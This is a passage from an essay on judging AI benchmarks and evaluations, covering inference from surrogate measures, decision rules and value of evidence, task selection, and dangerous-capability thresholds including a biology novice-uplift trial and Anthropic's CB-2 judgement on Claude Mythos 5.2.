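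The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between models' changes was zero on average, so a firm can't use one model's results to predict which questions will be fragile for another. Webpages and earlier questions and answers also changed individual results, but the questions they affected only partly overlapped with those affected by made-up words. A test with made-up words would therefore be a poor guide to which legal requests will be disrupted by irrelevant cases.

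These models answered with little or no reasoning. When GPT-5.4 reasoned even briefly, the changes became much smaller, though results on some questions still got much worse. Systems that reason at length are probably more stable than the table suggests.

A developer could avoid losing information by keeping the score for each item and the test conditions. Keeping only a score for each subject is less useful because changes can also cancel out within a subject. Reynolds doesn't insist that the developer publish all these records, since some items are confidential, and would accept giving an independent auditor access to them.

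### The charge of triviality

Reynolds argues that the inference can fail even when every field matches, and that the formula for $P(Z \mid B)$ shows exactly what is missing. This is a reply to the objection that nobody thinks evidence transfers automatically, and that the principle only tells people to make sure their studies match. The objection is fair as a point about logic, since the formula follows from elementary probability.

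Careful people have drawn false conclusions from separately supported steps, with serious consequences. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. Trials showed that the drug reduced arrhythmias, and patients with arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

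The formula applies if $B$ is whether a patient takes the drug, $D$ is whether the patient has arrhythmias, and $Z$ is whether the patient dies. Both steps had good evidence, but the chance of death for a patient with a given heart rhythm depended on whether the patient was taking the drug. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, this can happen if a treatment affects survival directly as well as through what doctors measure.

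This evidence doesn't establish how often evaluators of AI make this mistake. Reynolds gives one real case, the legal research tools, and the steps in it didn't connect at all. The examples of failure between steps that do connect are constructed. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that the condition can fail badly when models do the checking, but they don't show that people often rely on it without testing it.

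### The cost of a full check

The cost objection is harder to answer. The Ontario study needs 800 drafts, 800 reviews and 1,600 gradings. If it takes a lawyer an hour to list the authorities for one request, two lawyers who each do this for all 400 requests will spend 800 hours before the product drafts anything. Many firms would find it cheaper to write the memos themselves.

Some of this work is unnecessary for a narrow claim. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of final termination-clause memos are defective, the firm needs a sample of 99 memos with no defects, or 157 with only one defective. It doesn't have to grade the drafts, study the other request type or add irrelevant cases. Testing the final result directly can take less work than repairing a chain of inferences. But if the true defect rate is 1%, the chance that all 99 memos are free of defects is only 37%, so a small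 study will often be inconclusive. The firm would also learn less about which part of the process to retest after a change.

Reynolds answers that broad permission is expensive to justify because the firm has to show a lot. A firm with less money can audit a modest number of closed files, run the product alongside its ordinary work without using the results, and log errors. It should then allow only a narrower use and record rare failures and missing cases as unresolved. This advice is sensible, but a small firm may still be unable to afford enough evidence to justify any worthwhile use.

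Comparing the five fields of two studies costs almost nothing and would have exposed the gap in the vendors' claims. For steps that do meet, medicine has a similarly cheap check. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a measure such as arrhythmia can stand in for the outcome that matters. Adapted to the law firm, they are roughly these:

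- Could a higher-scoring system make the final memos worse in some way other than through the number of defective drafts, for example because lawyers trust it more?
- Could something else explain why better drafts went with better memos, such as easier requests?
- Could the higher-scoring system be preventing only the defects that lawyers would have caught anyway?

If the answer to all three is "probably not", the firm can join the steps with more confidence. The answers are judgements, and the people making them may overlook something. But in the example with strong and weak systems, the third question would have pointed to the problem, because reviewers caught all the extra defects in the weak systems' drafts.

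## Using a score to make a decision

The director at the software company needs more than an accurate forecast of system A's failure rate to decide whether to let A change the code without a human check. If engineers will undo 8% of A's changes next quarter, that rate could be trivial or ruinous, depending on how much harm a bad change does, how often the engineers' own changes fail, and what else the company could do.

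A decision therefore needs evidence that no benchmark provides: what the options are, how much harm each kind of error does and to whom, and how people will behave once the score has consequences. It also needs a judgement about values. In the law-firm example, Reynolds points out that a study can estimate how many memos will be defective, but the firm has to choose and defend its own limit of 3%.

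### One set of evidence, two decisions

Suppose a tool saves $20 a task, and an evaluation puts its error rate somewhere between 1% and 5%. Assume for now that staff would do the same tasks without errors. If the error rate is $p$ and each error costs $L$ dollars, the expected gain per task is

$$20 - pL$$

| Cost of an error | Gain at 1% errors | Gain at 5% errors | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
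| $300 | $17 | $5 | 6.7% |
| $1,000 | $10 | −$30 | 2% |

If an error costs $300, the tool pays for itself at every rate in the interval, and the company can go ahead without knowing the rate more precisely. If an error costs $1,000, the tool pays for itself only if the rate is below 2%, which is inside the interval, so the same evidence is not enough to decide.

More testing is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the company considers every error rate from 1% to 5% equally likely. If each error costs $1,000, the tool would lose an average of $10 a task, so without more evidence the company should not use it. But there is a one-in-four chance that the true rate is below 2%, in which case the tool would gain an average of $5 a task. Learning the exact rate is therefore worth at most $1.25 a task, or $12,500 for 10,000 tasks. If each error costs $300, the tool would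 gain money at any rate in this range, so learning the exact rate is worth nothing for this decision.

Adding an option, such as a review step, can help more than gathering more evidence. Suppose a reviewer can check each task for $6 and catch 80% of the errors. If each error costs $1,000, the gain is $12 a task at the low end of the interval and $4 at the high end. The company can go ahead if the reviewer also catches 80% of this tool's errors.

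The assumption about staff errors matters just as much. If staff make errors on 4% of tasks and each error also costs $1,000, using the tool costs less than using staff, even without a reviewer. The difference is $50 a task at the low end and $10 at the high end. A company that assumes its staff make no errors may reject a tool that would be better than what it has.

### Three conditions for a decision rule

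A decision rule specifies what to do at each score, such as buying any product that scores above 80. Freiesleben and Zezulka, drawing on Kane, give three conditions for using one:

- The rule reflects how much each course of action is worth for the intended goal.
- The rule is fair across the relevant subgroups.
- The rule has no undesirable systemic effects compared with alternative rules.

A decision rule must meet these conditions in addition to being supported by evidence about what the score means. If a rule is rejected because it fails these conditions, the benchmark may still be a good measure.

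The calculations above cover only the value of each action, and they add up costs regardless of who pays them. Suppose the company pays $300 of each $1,000 error and its customers pay the other $700. The company itself will then gain across the whole interval, but at an error rate of 5%, it gains $5 a task while its customers lose $35.

Averages can also hide unfairness. An overall error rate of 2% could combine a 1% rate for the 90% of customers who write in English with an 11% rate for the rest. If each error costs $300, the tool gains an average of $14 a task overall but loses $13 a task in other languages. The company could have staff keep handling those tasks. The condition does not define fairness, though, and people may disagree about whether the tool must serve both groups equally well or only leave neither group worse off.

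Some effects of a decision rule may not appear until many people follow it, so even a careful trial at one firm could miss them. If a hundred firms buy the model at the top of a leaderboard, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Reynolds warns that copying one component into many applications can turn a single unsupported assumption into a repeated, correlated failure.

The consequences of being wrong should also affect how much evidence people demand. In the Fragile Families case, Freiesleben and Zezulka consider that officials may give up on helpful policies if they wrongly conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable, or misdirect public money and harm the people it was meant for if they wrongly conclude that outcomes are highly predictable. How to balance these risks depends partly on values.

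### How people respond to a score

People change their behaviour when a score starts to matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that school examinations can influence what teachers teach. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about AI developers, who use benchmarks to direct further training. If a benchmark doesn't measure the ability developers care about, the training may amount to teaching to the test.

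Suppose models scoring above 80 on a coding benchmark have rarely broken a company's code, so the company makes 80 its cut-off. A developer then trains a model on the benchmark's answer format, which raises its score from 76 to 82 without changing the code it writes. The company's records were accurate, but they came from a time when nobody was trying to reach 80.

Under some rules, developers benefit from low scores instead. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the high-risk class have many more obligations. A developer that wants to avoid these obligations could lower its model's score without cheating, by giving the model few attempts or a basic harness. Anyone who relies on such a score should ask who ran the test and what they stood to gain.

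The company's own staff may respond as well. Suppose a tool makes errors on 1% of routine tasks in a pilot. If each error costs $1,000, the company gains $10 a task by using the tool. Staff come to trust it and start giving it harder tasks, on which it makes errors 7% of the time. Once harder tasks make up a third of its work, the overall error rate is 3%, and the company loses $10 a task. The forecast was correct for the tasks in the pilot, but adopting the tool changed the mix of tasks.

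### Base rates and selection ratios

In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests in Selection* (1939), H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell showed that a test can still be very useful for choosing workers when its correlation with job performance is only 0.5, which leaves three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. Psychologists had usually judged employment tests by this correlation, but a test's usefulness also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who would do the job satisfactorily, and on the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the employer hires.

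The same reasoning applies to choosing tasks for an AI system. Suppose the software company has 1,000 bug reports and wants to give some to A. A predictor scores each report, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of A's fixes. The table shows the share of A's fixes that would be satisfactory if scores and quality jointly followed a bell-shaped distribution, as Taylor and Russell assumed.

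| Reports that A could fix satisfactorily | Reports chosen at random | Top half by score | Top tenth by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. If A can fix only a tenth of the reports, choosing the top tenth by score more than triples its success rate. If A can fix nearly all of them, choosing by score can raise that rate only slightly. The predictor also helps less when the company gives A more of the reports, and it doesn't help at all if A has to handle every report.

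### Judging a test by the decisions it improves

The table doesn't show how much a good fix is worth or how much harm a bad one does. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser supplied this part of the theory in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957). They argued that the value of a test is how much it improves on the best decision available without it, minus the cost of testing.

Suppose A could fix half of the 1,000 reports. A good fix saves $40, a bad one costs $60 to find and redo, and scoring all the reports costs $1,000. Without the predictor, A would lose $10 on an average report, so the best decision would be not to use A at all. That decision is worth zero. With the predictor, the company has better options:

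| Reports given to A | Satisfactory fixes | Value before the cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 84% | $2,400 |
| Top 330 | 73% | $4,200 |
| Top 500 | 67% | $3,300 |
| All 1,000 | 50% | −$10,000 |

The company should keep giving reports to A as long as the next one has more than a 60% chance of success, which is the break-even point for these costs. It reaches that point after about 330 reports. Stopping there is worth more than choosing the option with the highest success rate, and it leaves the company $3,200 better off than without the predictor, after paying for the scoring.

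Now suppose a bad fix costs only $10 to redo. The company then gains an average of $15 on each report it gives A, so without the predictor, it would give A every report and gain $15,000. With the predictor, it would hold back only the 70 or so reports with less than a 20% chance of success, which saves about $200. The predictor is just as accurate as before, but it is no longer worth buying because scoring the reports costs $1,000.

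Cronbach and Gleser also distinguished selection from placement, in which everyone gets an assignment and the decision is which one. If every report must go to either A or B, a score that measures only how hard a report is may be useless, because it could predict both systems' results very well without showing which would do better on a given report. The company needs a score that predicts the difference between their results.

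### When a strength can offset a weakness

In an average over several domains, a high score in one makes up for a low score in another. This is reasonable if the results have a common unit, such as money or hours, if the same people receive the gains and bear the losses, and if the average weights each domain by its share of the work. In the first section's invented table, A scored 80% on coding and 70% on translation, while B scored 68% and 78%. If these rates also held for a company's own tasks and every success were worth the same, a company whose tasks were 70% coding and 30% translation would succeed on 77% of them with A and 71% with B. If the proportions were reversed, it would succeed on 73% with A and 75% with B.

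When a single task requires several skills, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Suppose a legal product has to find the right cases and then apply them correctly. One product finds the right cases 98% of the time and applies them correctly 50% of the time, while another succeeds at each step 72% of the time. The first has the higher average, 74% against 72%. But if the steps are independent, it completes only 49% of tasks, compared with 52% for the second.

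In other situations, people decide that no gain could compensate for a certain outcome. Reynolds calls this a red line. The law firm's ban on citations that lead to no source is an example. A red line makes sense when the law or a professional duty forbids the outcome, when the harm is irreversible, or when the harm falls on people who get none of the benefit.

Evidence can't determine where to draw a red line, and it may not be enough to show that a product never crosses it. If 200 test memos contain no false citations, as many as 1.5% of the product's memos could still contain one, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a firm that produced 10,000 memos a year would send out 150 with false citations. A firm that can't tolerate any needs a separate safeguard, such as a program that blocks every memo with a citation it can't find.

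Hard limits also exclude adequate products. Suppose a buyer sets five of them, and an adequate product has a 90% chance of passing the test for each. If the results are independent, the product will pass all five only 59% of the time. It is therefore better to reserve hard limits for outcomes that no other benefit could offset.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Some AI developers set similar limits for dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and commit to taking stronger precautions when a model reaches one. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model with CB-1 capabilities as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

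Leaving out safeguards that are needed can cost far more than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose extra safeguards would block $10 million worth of legitimate research, and an attack would cause $100 billion of damage. The safeguards are worth having if they reduce the probability of an attack by more than one in 10,000. Even if researchers could run independent trials, they would need about 30,000 without an attack to show that the probability was below that level. In practice, they have to study intermediate steps, such as whether a model helps people with laboratory work.

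### The trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a randomised trial of this kind. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

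Leading models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of participants with models (four of 77) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (five of 76). In a companion survey, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively.

This result doesn't show that the models were no help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of participants with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

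Whether this is enough evidence depends on the decision, as it did for the tool with a 1% to 5% error rate. If officials would require new safeguards only for a fivefold increase in success, the interval is low enough for them to decide against new safeguards for these models and tasks. If they would act on a 50% increase, they need more evidence, because the true increase could be above or below 50%.

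The trial supports the conclusion that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks. It is also good evidence against treating a high benchmark score as a measure of practical help. Hong and colleagues suggest that the two differ partly because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

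This result doesn't show that current models would give novices equally little help. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that models can complete has grown more than tenfold since the trial's models were new. That measure doesn't cover biology, but the growth is reason enough not to assume that the result still holds. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns the work of experts. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working in secret would have to set up first.

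### Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Participants used the model to write reports on stand-in problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

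The judgement supports a decision not to add the precautions reserved for CB-2, but a model below that threshold can still be dangerous in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats that model as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic also had options between releasing the model without restrictions and withholding it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that everyone can use the model as Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos. Like the $6 check in the earlier example, this arrangement makes the decision depend less on an uncertain estimate, as long as the safeguards work and the approval process keeps out people who would misuse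 the model.

The estimate is uncertain. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and expressed "some uncertainty" about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The update may be justified, but "below CB-2" may not mean the same thing before and after it. Anthropic also ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, and a developer gains from a release even though the public bears most of the risk.

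Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but doubts that this way of testing will predict a sudden jump in ability. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides the improvement is not enough to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz asks what result would have been enough, and expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back.

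This argument concerns the method and doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold. Its strongest point is about the missing trigger. If nobody has said beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed the test or the testers changed their standard. Anthropic could reply that no single number captures expert judgement, and that publishing one would give developers something to train against. It could still commit to a provisional trigger, such as a stricter outside review if any report scores above 5 for feasibility.

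A trigger also needs to be set below the score at which danger begins. Suppose danger begins at a feasibility score of 6, and a new model usually raises the best score by half a point but occasionally by three points. If the best score is 3, the next model could be dangerous. A developer that waited for a score of 6 before starting work on new safeguards might have a finished model and no safeguards ready. Starting at 3 would avoid this, but the developer would often prepare safeguards that the next model didn't need.

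A margin would not help if users found a better way to use a model after its release, because the earlier test would have underestimated what the model could do. As methods improve, the developer would have to repeat the test and tighten the safeguards if necessary. It can do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Publishing weights therefore calls for a wider margin.
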